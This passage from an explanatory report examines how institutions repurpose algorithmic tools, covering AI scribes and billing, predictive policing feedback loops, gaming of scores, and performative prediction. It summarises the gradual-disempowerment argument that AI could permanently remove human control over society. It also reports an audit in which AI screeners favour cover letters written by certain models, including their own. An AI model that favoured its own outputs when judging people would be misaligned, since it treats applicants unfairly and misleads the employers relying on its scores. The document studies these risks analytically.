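Insurers' behaviour elsewhere suggests that the payment rule matters more than the kind of organisation. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run a version of the government's health programme and receive more money for members with more recorded illnesses, so they want fuller records. The hospital association cites a 2025 estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that recording more illnesses in this way contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. The same company can therefore argue that its members are very sick when the government is paying, and that doctors exaggerate those members' illnesses when it pays the doctors.

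Both sides also use AI in prior authorisation, where a doctor needs an insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Software makes requests, questions and appeals easier to produce, so each side can send more of them. A tool that saves staff time on each request can therefore leave them with more work overall. Some participants at PHTI's meeting described "bot wars", and one health-care provider said the review queue kept growing because bots never stop asking questions. Each round costs an insurer an estimated $40–50 and a provider $20–30.

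Participants at PHTI's meeting suggested remedies such as requiring hospitals to disclose when AI has helped to choose a code, and lowering the price of higher-level visits where billing has jumped suddenly. Lower prices would reduce the reward for intensive coding, but they would also penalise a clinic whose patients really had become sicker. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency responsible for Medicare, expects costs to rise before they fall, and has warned that AI will "turbocharge" billing in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). A hospital that buys a scribe for the revenue should expect the rules to change before it has recovered its costs.

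### A police list meant partly to offer help

An institution can repurpose a tool even when nobody earns a fee from it. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department piloted its Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people estimated to be at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The department sent the names to local commanders so they could intervene early. An officer might visit someone on the list to warn them about the consequences of further violence and offer help from social services.

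Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the researchers found no effect on homicides across the city. But police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened.

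Officers may have turned a list intended to prevent violence into an investigative tool. The evidence for this is indirect. The study matched people statistically rather than choosing them at random, so those on the list may already have been more involved in shootings. The police department also objected that the study covered an early version of the list, which had since been replaced. The department stopped using the list in 2019.

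The suggested explanation is plausible because police departments give detectives credit for solving a shooting, but nobody can easily identify a shooting that was prevented because someone accepted help. Commanders also received little practical direction about what to do with the names. Duke's hospital, by contrast, gave particular nurses the job of following up each sepsis alert. Chicago might have kept closer to its original aim if it had given the list to people whose job was to arrange help, and had required a fresh review before detectives could use it. The Council on Criminal Justice now advises such a review for any new use.

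### Do institutions come to value what they measure?

Repurposing a tool changes what people do with it, and they may also come to believe that what it measures is what matters. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which people with rich and subtle values adopt a simpler version of them, often a number, because an institution supplies it ready-made. A doctor might start out wanting a note that helps the next doctor understand the patient, and end up thinking that a good note is one that supports billing at Level 4. These aims can conflict, since a colleague in a hurry may prefer a short note with only the important details.

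Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* that AI is changing nursing in ways that technical tests do not capture. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines the experiences of real nurses. She has to work a shift she had asked to have off, because she can't find anyone able to override the hospital's scheduling system, and then spends much of the night correcting AI-written summaries. Her story illustrates problems that nurses have met, but not how often those problems occur or whether they usually occur together.

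Wells and Park examine three tools, including a scheduling system called Timpani. According to Bot Mutiny, nurses at the hospital company HCA Healthcare told *Wired* that Timpani leaves shifts short of staff and ignores their requests. HCA responds that nursing leaders make the final decisions. If the nurses are right, the hospital is in practice aiming partly to keep staffing close to the system's forecast, and gives less weight to what nurses know about their patients and their own lives. But managers were trying to limit staffing costs long before AI. To show that managers' values had changed, researchers would need to know how managers made the same trade-off before the system arrived.

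Courts provide some evidence that people can keep their values after a tool is introduced. Virginia's judges remained lenient to the young despite the scores, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned towards their old bail practice. In both states, judges had wide discretion and their income did not depend on the tool. Nurses and salaried doctors usually have less freedom to ignore their employer's measure, so they may be more vulnerable to value capture, though nobody has compared the professions directly.

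One way to tell a change in values from a response to money is to see what happens when the payment rule changes. Suppose a hospital moves from fees for each visit to a fixed yearly payment per patient that does not depend on recorded illness. If its managers lose interest in visit levels, they were responding to the old rule, and the new contract has solved the problem. If they still rank doctors by the average level they bill, they have come to treat that number as a sign of good work, and changing their minds requires an argument about what the hospital is for.

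### What happens when institutions need fewer people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the concern about institutional values to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government needs officials, soldiers and workers who pay tax, and a firm needs employees. These people have leverage, even if they never use it, because they can leave, strike or refuse an order.

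If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to rely on fewer people. An institution that keeps relying on them may lose to its competitors. As human work becomes less important, people lose leverage, and institutions have less reason to serve them. The effects can also spread to other institutions, for example if firms with few employees use their profits to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, even if no AI system deceived or attacked anyone.

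Hospitals bought AI scribes to relieve burnout partly because exhausted doctors leave and are expensive to replace. A hospital that needed few doctors would have less financial reason to care whether they were exhausted. The British miners who left for the factories had the same kind of leverage, though managers were slow to respond to it.

Critics can point out that institutions already serve many people whose work they do not need. Democracies provide pensions and medical care for retired people, who have votes, legal rights and families. This is strong evidence that usefulness is not the only source of influence. It is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and would resist if a government abandoned the old.

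A second reply is that AI could strengthen ordinary people. If everyone had a capable assistant that faithfully followed their wishes, they could use it to understand a hospital bill, challenge an official or organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may follow instructions but do not think this is enough, since a firm's AI would follow the firm's wishes just as faithfully. Much would then depend on who has the better systems and whether the law gives people rights they can enforce.

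History is only a rough guide. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many political scientists have argued that this makes them less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged that claim in 2011, after studying countries over long periods and finding no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Institutions that people build while they have leverage can apparently survive losing some of it, which is a reason to establish rights of appeal and public oversight early.

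The general mechanism is credible, but permanent disempowerment would also require votes, property and law to fail as substitutes for economic leverage, and it is uncertain whether they would. A single institution can check for a smaller version of the problem. If an agency automates its enquiries desk and dismisses most of the staff, it can record whether people with unusual problems wait longer for an answer, particularly those who have no other agency to turn to. It can also ask who is left on the staff to object on their behalf.

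### Who pays, who gains and which figure managers will report

Before signing a contract, an institution should find out which budget will pay for the tool in its second and third years. An innovation fund may cover an AI scribe at first without expecting a profit. If the cost then moves to a department that has to break even, that department will probably look for revenue. The institution should also check whether the vendor takes a share of additional billing, which would give it a reason to make its software suggest more billing codes.

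The institution should also work out who gains when people use the tool more, and who bears the cost. With scribes, the hospital, the vendor and doctors whose pay depends on how much they bill may all gain. Patients may get more attention, but those who pay a percentage of each bill will pay more for a visit billed at a higher level. Insurers can pass their costs on through higher premiums. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, forecast a 9% rise in medical costs in employers' plans in 2027 and named AI documentation software as one of the largest causes. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) makes clear that this ranking reflects what insurers told PwC, so it is better evidence of what insurers will charge than of how scribes have affected costs.

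Managers should agree in advance which figure they will report to the board. For a scribe bought to reduce burnout, it could be the hours doctors spend on notes in the evening, along with a regular burnout survey. They should also track the share of visits billed at Levels 4 and 5, with an independent audit of a sample, because a rise in that share would be an early sign of repurposing. For a list like Chicago's, the number of people who accepted help would be a better headline figure than the number officers visited, and any arrest that began with the list should trigger a review. If the institution lets staff move a threshold, it should record who asked for the change and which budget benefited.

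Before buying a tool, managers can also imagine that its easiest benefit to count has disappeared. Suppose a scribe costs $2,400 per doctor per year and brings in $3,044, as it did on average at UCSF. If insurers cut their rates and eliminate that revenue, the hospital has to decide whether less exhausted doctors and more attentive consultations are worth $2,400. If managers would cancel the contract, they are buying the scribe for its revenue, and they should write that down as its stated objective and tell the doctors and patients whose conversations it will record.

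## Anticipating how the people being assessed will respond

Even if managers keep to the purpose they wrote down, the people the tool assesses have their own aims. A loan applicant wants the loan and a job seeker wants the interview, whatever the lender or employer is trying to measure. Once they know their score affects the decision, they have a reason to raise it. Responding to measurement in this way is a form of reactivity.

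### Law schools and their rankings

In the best-known study of reactivity, *Rankings and Reactivity*, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2007) examined how American law schools responded to the yearly list in *U.S. News & World Report*. The list ranked each school on a combination of its students' entry-test scores, graduates' employment, spending and reputation. The schools had not asked to be ranked, but deans could not ignore the list because applicants and employers read it.

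Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms. One is commensuration, turning different qualities into amounts on a common scale. For example, a school that trains lawyers for poor rural counties might rank 90th on the same list where one that trains them for large firms ranks 40th, so the rural school now looks like a worse version of the other. The second mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a school's rank came from a survey of academics and lawyers, who knew little about most of the schools and could fall back on last year's ranking. Good applicants also chose higher-ranked schools, which then reported better test scores.

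Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some placed students with low scores in part-time programmes because *U.S. News* counted only full-time students, though it later began to count part-time students too. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. The study relies heavily on interviews, so it is better evidence of how schools responded than of how many did so.

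Gaming raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Moving weak students to a part-time programme is gaming, but running a better careers office is improvement, because more graduates find work. The scholarships are harder to classify. A school that uses them to attract better applicants does have stronger students, but another school has lost those students, and the change doesn't mean that anyone has learned more law.

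The same distinction applies to credit. Podimata's survey of research on the problem, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), contrasts an applicant who opens extra credit accounts to raise a score with one who pays off a debt. Both scores may rise, but only the second applicant has become more likely to repay.

### A lender moves its cut-off

Computer scientists study gaming with a model called strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. A lender announces a rule for approving loans. An applicant with true features x sees the rule and can present altered features x′ instead, at a cost c(x, x′). If approval is worth v to someone whom the lender would otherwise refuse, that person presents x′ when it would win approval and

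v > c(x, x′)

The basic model assumes that the effort has no effect on whether the person repays, so all of it is gaming.

Suppose a lender approves applicants with a score of at least 600. A loan is worth a little over $200 to each of them, and raising a score costs $4 a point, so nobody will raise it by more than 50 points. Applicants from 550 to 599 pay to reach 600 and get loans, although they are no more likely to repay than before. The lender notices the extra defaults and moves the cut-off to 650. This shuts out the whole group, because even someone who starts at 599 can reach only 649. But an applicant who starts at 620, who was always a sound borrower, must now spend $120 to get a loan.

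| True score | Cut-off 600, nobody responds | Cut-off 600, applicants respond | Cut-off 650, applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550–599 | Refused | Approved after effort | Refused |
| 600–649 | Approved | Approved | Approved after effort |
| 650 and above | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The lender ends up with exactly the borrowers it originally wanted, and its accuracy looks as good as before, but sound applicants pay for this. If 1,000 of them have scores spread evenly between 600 and 649, they need 25.5 extra points on average and together spend about $102,000. Insurers make a similar adjustment when they cut their rates for every clinic because some bill more, which leaves clinics that have not changed their billing with lower payments.

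Raising a score may also cost some applicants more than others. Suppose half of them pay $8 a point, perhaps because they have no savings to move between accounts or cannot take time off work. They can raise their scores by only 25 points. At a cut-off of 650, the lender refuses those with true scores from 600 to 624, while approving people with the same true scores who pay $4 a point. If it lowers the cut-off to 625 to include them, it also approves applicants with true scores from 575 to 599 who pay $4 a point. No single cut-off admits every sound applicant and keeps out everyone else. More generally, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that when institutions guard against gaming, they put a greater burden on people who deserve approval, and that this burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups.

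The example assumes that everyone knows the rule and calculates correctly. Podimata points out that people seldom have full information about how an institution decides. A sound applicant with a score of 620 who doesn't know that others are raising theirs will be turned away when the cut-off is 650. The lender can also misjudge its applicants. If only a tenth of them would game the score, raising the cut-off by 50 points may exclude far more good borrowers than bad ones. Podimata describes work by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which standard methods for resisting gaming proved brittle when people did not respond exactly as the model assumed.

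### Facebook starts rewarding comments

Publishers and political parties have responded to a ranking system much as law schools have. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. The stated aim was to improve users' well-being, but the system had to rely on things it could count. According to internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30.

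An article that starts a quarrel can attract more comments than one that readers enjoy. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking system rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say, which had drawn about 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80% because of the change in ranking.

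That figure is the team's own estimate, and parties have many other reasons to attack their opponents. Facebook replied that political division predated its ranking change and had other causes. Both points are fair, but they concern how divided the country was and do little to undermine the narrower claim that people who posted for a living worked out what the system rewarded and posted more of it.

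A small trial can easily miss how people will adapt to a new rule. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. After three months, they found no significant effect on political polarisation. But publishers were still writing for the ranking that everyone else had, so the experiment could measure how readers responded to a different selection of posts, but not how publishers would respond to a different rule. Piloting a tool on a few applicants has the same limitation, because applicants have little reason to learn to game a rule that affects so few of them.

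### When anyone can send a tailored letter

Whereas Facebook changed what it rewarded, employers on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com kept looking for the same thing while it became much easier to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on the site between January 2021 and July 2024, and their 2.7 million applications. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short letter. The researchers used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the letters for how closely they related to the job, and used click records to estimate how long applicants had spent on them.

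Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by about $26. Tailoring was what economists call a costly signal. Able workers found it more worthwhile to read the advertisement carefully and write a specific reply, so a specific reply was evidence of ability. This worked even though the average applicant spent under a minute and a half. Workers who sent tailored letters were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

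In April 2023 the site introduced a button that wrote the letter automatically. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average on an 18-point scale, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of a more tailored letter had fallen from $26 to about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted how well the job would go. Time spent still did, but employers could not see it. (If the site displayed it, applicants could leave the page open while they made lunch.)

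There is little sign that employers penalised good programmers for poor English before ChatGPT, so AI may not have had such a penalty to remove. Employers valued evidence that the applicant had thought about their particular job, and placed no measurable value on clear English, a professional tone or the other general qualities in the researchers' score.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because applicants competed more on price. This is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight. Workers completed almost the same share of jobs after ChatGPT as before, which is evidence against a large fall in the quality of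 hires. However, AI may also have helped weaker programmers finish their work.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same site to study how employers responded. Over eight months of 2023, they compared workers whose membership plans included the new button with workers whose plans did not. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the button. Across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell further among employers who had hired recently. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs on the site, rose by 22%.

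That response makes sense for each employer, but it favours established workers over newcomers. It may not help employers much either, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but newcomers could still have lost work to established workers without changing the totals.

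Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other people and systems will change their behaviour and make those patterns obsolete. This is plausible for a powerful system that many people have reason to study. On Freelancer.com, however, employers heavily rewarded tailored letters, yet the average level of tailoring stayed stable until language models arrived. Even with a large reward, tailoring remained a useful signal while it took work to fake. An institution should therefore reconsider its forecast whenever a new product makes its inputs easier to produce, even if its own tool has not changed.

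### AI on both sides of hiring

Employers now also use language models to read job applications. LinkedIn's chief executive says that job seekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

When an AI model scores job applications, the applicant's choice of AI model to write them can affect the score. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Every model wrote for the same candidates and jobs, so differences in score between the models' letters came from the writing.

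When the screening models saw only the letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the most, 0.45 points on average, and those by the least favoured model lost 0.53. That model was one of two small ones that people can run free on a laptop, and all nine screening models marked down letters from both. With the CV attached, the largest average gain shrank to 0.12 points, which is small next to the 2.25-point gap between strong and moderate candidates on their CVs alone but matters near a cut-off. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a disfavoured model and moderate ones a favoured model, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place.

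Some models also gave higher scores to their own writing, though by at most 0.22 points when the CV was attached. Pagan and colleagues cite earlier research by Xu and colleagues that compared AI-written CVs with human-written ones and found a much larger advantage. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage may shrink as more applicants use AI, leaving the people who write their own applications furthest behind.

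The audit used simulated applicants who never edited their letters, and no employer hired anyone. Even so, it shows why an employer has to test a screening model on the full set of documents it will receive. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least neutral screener when it saw only letters and the most neutral when it also saw CVs. If the choice of writing model still matters in that test, applicants will have a reason to game the screening by finding out which model the employer uses and paying for the matching writing product.

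### Three remedies and their costs

A lender can keep its rule secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to it, but this also stops honest applicants from finding out what they should improve or challenging a mistake. US lenders must in any case give people the main reasons for a refusal. Some applicants will also learn more about a secret rule than others, for example because they have a cousin at the bank. In work that Podimata summarises, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a rule can increase errors, because a lender that publishes its rule can predict how people will respond and allow for it. Braverman and Garg found that adding some randomness to decisions can improve accuracy, but a lender might struggle to defend that in court if two identical applicants asked why only one of them got a loan.

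Another approach is to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a supervised test, a live interview or a verified work history. AI has made interviews cheaper. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes a trial in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants to an AI voice interviewer or a human one. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and more of the applicants were still employed a month later. This suggests that an AI interview can still reveal something useful about an applicant, at least for one recruitment provider and one kind of job. It does not show that interviews will stay hard to fake once applicants can get answers from an AI assistant during them.

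Evidence that is hard or expensive to produce can also exclude capable people who are poor or new. A signal is informative when it is easier to produce for people who can do the job than for people who cannot. A test that costs everyone $300 mostly identifies people who can afford the fee. Requiring a work history creates a related problem, because people have to get work before they can build one.

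*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) offers a partial answer. In its mathematical model, an employer sees qualifications and work history but has to infer other abilities from material that applicants can manipulate. As applicants with the same record differ more in their skill at manipulation, the best hiring rule comes to ignore that material and select on the record alone. Short of that extreme, the employer can do nearly as well as possible by accepting people with strong records directly and letting some of the others compete through what they submit. This competition gives newcomers a chance, but how much of one depends on how badly AI has already damaged the submissions as evidence of ability.

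The most attractive remedy is to reward things that people can raise only by getting better. A lender, for example, might give more weight to paying off debt and none to the number of credit cards. Podimata describes a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a simple weighted sum of features can be enough to encourage real improvement when the institution deals with one person. But it is hard to know which features cause the outcome. A model trained on past records learns which features correlate with repayment, and Miller and colleagues showed that designing a rule that encourages improvement but not gaming amounts to working out cause and effect. People also can't change some of the features that predict well, so a lender that drops those features may encourage more improvement but make worse predictions. Even a good measure can reward bad behaviour. A law school could raise its bar exam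 pass rate by teaching students better or by expelling the weakest before they sit the exam.

Before launch, an institution can ask, for each of the tool's inputs, how someone could change it most cheaply, whether doing so would change the outcome, and who could not afford it. A lender could also pay a few credit advisers to raise the scores of test applicants on a fixed budget. The lender would then learn roughly how many points $200 buys, which it needs to know before raising a cut-off from 600 to 650.

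## Checking whether the tool's outputs change the data it learns from

Applicants who raise their scores also change the records that the lender will use to train its next model. This is a feedback loop, and such loops can start even when nobody is trying to influence the tool. Three kinds are worth separating because each needs a different remedy.

In a recording loop, the tool affects which outcomes the institution records. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never learns when it wrongly refused someone. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the outcome itself. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may cause the borrower to default. In a feature loop, people change the information that goes into the tool, as loan applicants do in strategic classification. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish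 and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives the example of a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because high-risk patients receive extra follow-up care.

Several feedback loops can run at once. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a judge will remove a child from home. A high score can prompt an investigation, which could uncover neglect that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, or could add to the family's difficulties and make removal more likely. Either way, the high score would look correct in the county's records.

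### Sending police where they have already found crime

Police learn about crime when residents report it or when officers come across it on patrol. Officers can discover crime only where they go, so a tool that determines where they patrol also influences the data it later learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to work out the consequences.

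The model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of red and black balls that represent past crime records. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits neighbourhood A if it was red or B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. A neighbourhood with more recorded crime therefore gets more visits. The model uses the optimistic assumption that officers find crime in each neighbourhood at its true rate.

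Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match crime, so two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate should each get half the visits, but the model can settle on almost any split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of visits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 200 red balls for A and 100 black ones for B, A will probably keep getting about two-thirds of the visits, even if the old records were wrong.

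If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, then in the long run B gets every visit. A trip to B is slightly more likely than a trip to A to add a ball, and each ball added for B makes another trip there more likely.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the department's aim. If it wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible, it should send everyone to B, although it would then never notice if crime rose in A. The shift to B can also take a very long time. With one visit a day and 100 balls of each colour at the start, A would still get about 47% of visits after ten years, by a rough calculation. The shift is a more practical concern where crime rates differ more, or where the software discards old records quickly.

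Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for Oakland, California, including past drug-crime records and estimates of actual drug use based on a health survey. The area with the most records had an estimated 3.69 incidents a day, and the area with the second most had 2.82. To match those estimates, the first area should get 56.7% of patrols. When only discovered incidents added balls and old balls gradually disappeared, the first area ended up with all the patrols. The researchers then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime in roughly the way seismologists forecast aftershocks. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

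Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive no matter where the officer is. If the department weights reported and discovered incidents equally, the paper's formula gives A 46.4% of visits in the 10% and 11% example, very close to the correct 47.6%. The error grows with the gap in crime rates. With rates of 5% and 20%, the quieter neighbourhood should get 20% of visits but gets about 13%.

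To remove the remaining error, Ensign and colleagues discard some incidents that officers discover. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in both. The records then contain 90 crimes from A and 10 from B. The department keeps each record from A with 10% probability, the share of days spent in B, and each record from B with 90% probability, the share spent in A. About nine records remain from each neighbourhood, matching the equal crime rates. The department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, a standard method in survey research.

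In the Oakland simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the estimated crime rates, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. A police department could use the correction without access to the vendor's software, because it changes only the input data. But it works only if officers and residents record crime at the same rate everywhere. If officers make more arrests for the same behaviour in one neighbourhood, adjusting for the number of patrols will not remove that bias.

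All of these results come from mathematics and simulation, and patrols in Ensign and colleagues' model never deter crime. Evidence from the field is harder to interpret. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by The Markup, a news outlet, which found that predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in US neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. A feedback loop could cause that pattern, but so could biased records from before the software was introduced or real differences in crime.

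In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues reported on a randomised experiment in Los Angeles. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over years, because switching methods from day to day gave a loop no time to develop separately under each.

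The neighbourhoods harmed may also differ between cities. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that feedback concentrated police in parts of Baltimore too, but it did not find the bias against Black neighbourhoods that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. In the simulations, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than sending officers to known hotspots, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. A city that ran only a short trial could therefore miss the growth in bias, which is the method's main disadvantage.

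### Forecasts that help to cause a death

In medicine, a prediction can change what happens to the patient as well as what the hospital records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

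Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the hospital used to treat them all. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without. Under the new policy, 20 more patients therefore die within six months.

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the extra deaths are all among patients with a poor forecast. A manager who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

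A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would correctly predict 20%, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and later checks would keep finding the forecast accurate.

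van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that good calibration can be a bad sign. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A hospital that bought the model to improve treatment decisions would have gained nothing.

The researchers used no patient data, so they cannot say how often such harm occurs. In their numerical experiments, it occurred even without extreme treatment effects. Doctors do use forecasts this way. For example, one purpose of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is to avoid over-treating patients with poor prospects. That is sensible if treatment would not help them, but a forecast of survival under existing care does not show whether treatment would help.

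Existing care can also make a model underestimate risk. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. The patients with asthma had done well in the past because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had given such patients less care because of their low scores, it would have removed the reason the scores were low.

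### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

When doctors prevent what a model predicts, the model appears to have been wrong. Suppose a ward has 100 patients the model rates high-risk and 100 it rates low-risk. Without extra care, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk ones would deteriorate, which gives the model an AUC of 0.70. The ward starts treating all the high-risk patients early, and only 10 of them deteriorate. The model has helped to prevent 30 of the 50 expected emergencies, but a manager might well switch it off because its AUC has fallen to 0.50 and 90 of its 100 warnings look like false alarms.

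If Duke's nurses prevent sepsis by following up alerts, Sepsis Watch will look less accurate in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the possibility that this happened to another sepsis model, which performed poorly in a 2021 evaluation. But that model may just have been bad, and evaluators cannot tell which explanation is right from its accuracy after deployment.

What a change in AUC means depends on which patients the hospital treated before it deployed the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the meaning for the simplest cases.

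| Before the tool | With the tool | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Patients with good prospects treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody treated | Only patients with good prospects treated | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies to a hospital that has two groups of patients in a steady mix and used to treat either everyone or no one. Most hospitals treated only some patients, so they cannot look up the answer in the table. They need to know whose treatment changed and how those patients fared.

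### The mathematics of performative prediction

The general problem is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself because people would act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one forecast can still come true after publication, as long as small changes in the forecast do not cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

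Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to models that make predictions about individuals. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. A case z consists of a person's features, x, and an outcome, y. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that case. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases that will arise if the institution deploys the model with settings θ. The performative risk is the average loss on those cases:

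PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

An institution that retrains its model picks the settings that would have done best on the data it has just collected, which came from the previous model:

θ_next = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_current)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ.

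Suppose a news site has two equally common types of visitor, x = 1 and x = −1, and predicts whether each will click on a sports story. The model's prediction is 1/2 + θx. The true probability of a click is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)x

Here ε (epsilon) is how strongly the predictions influence visitors, perhaps because the site displays sports more prominently to people it expects to click. Without that influence, type 1 visitors would click at a rate of 1/2 + μ (mu) and the others at 1/2 − μ. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. The rates without influence would then be 60% and 40%.

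A model trained on those visitors would have θ = 0.1. Once the site uses it, type 1 visitors click 62.5% of the time, so retraining raises θ to 0.125. That raises the click rate again, to just over 63%. Each round sets the new θ to μ + εθ, and the process stops changing when θ = μ + εθ, or

θ_stable = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.1 / 0.75 ≈ 0.133

To find the optimum, write a for μ + εθ. The average squared error has two parts: the unavoidable uncertainty about a click, 1/4 − a², and the squared gap between the true and predicted probabilities, (a − θ)². Adding these and substituting for a gives

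PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is smallest at

θ_optimal = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

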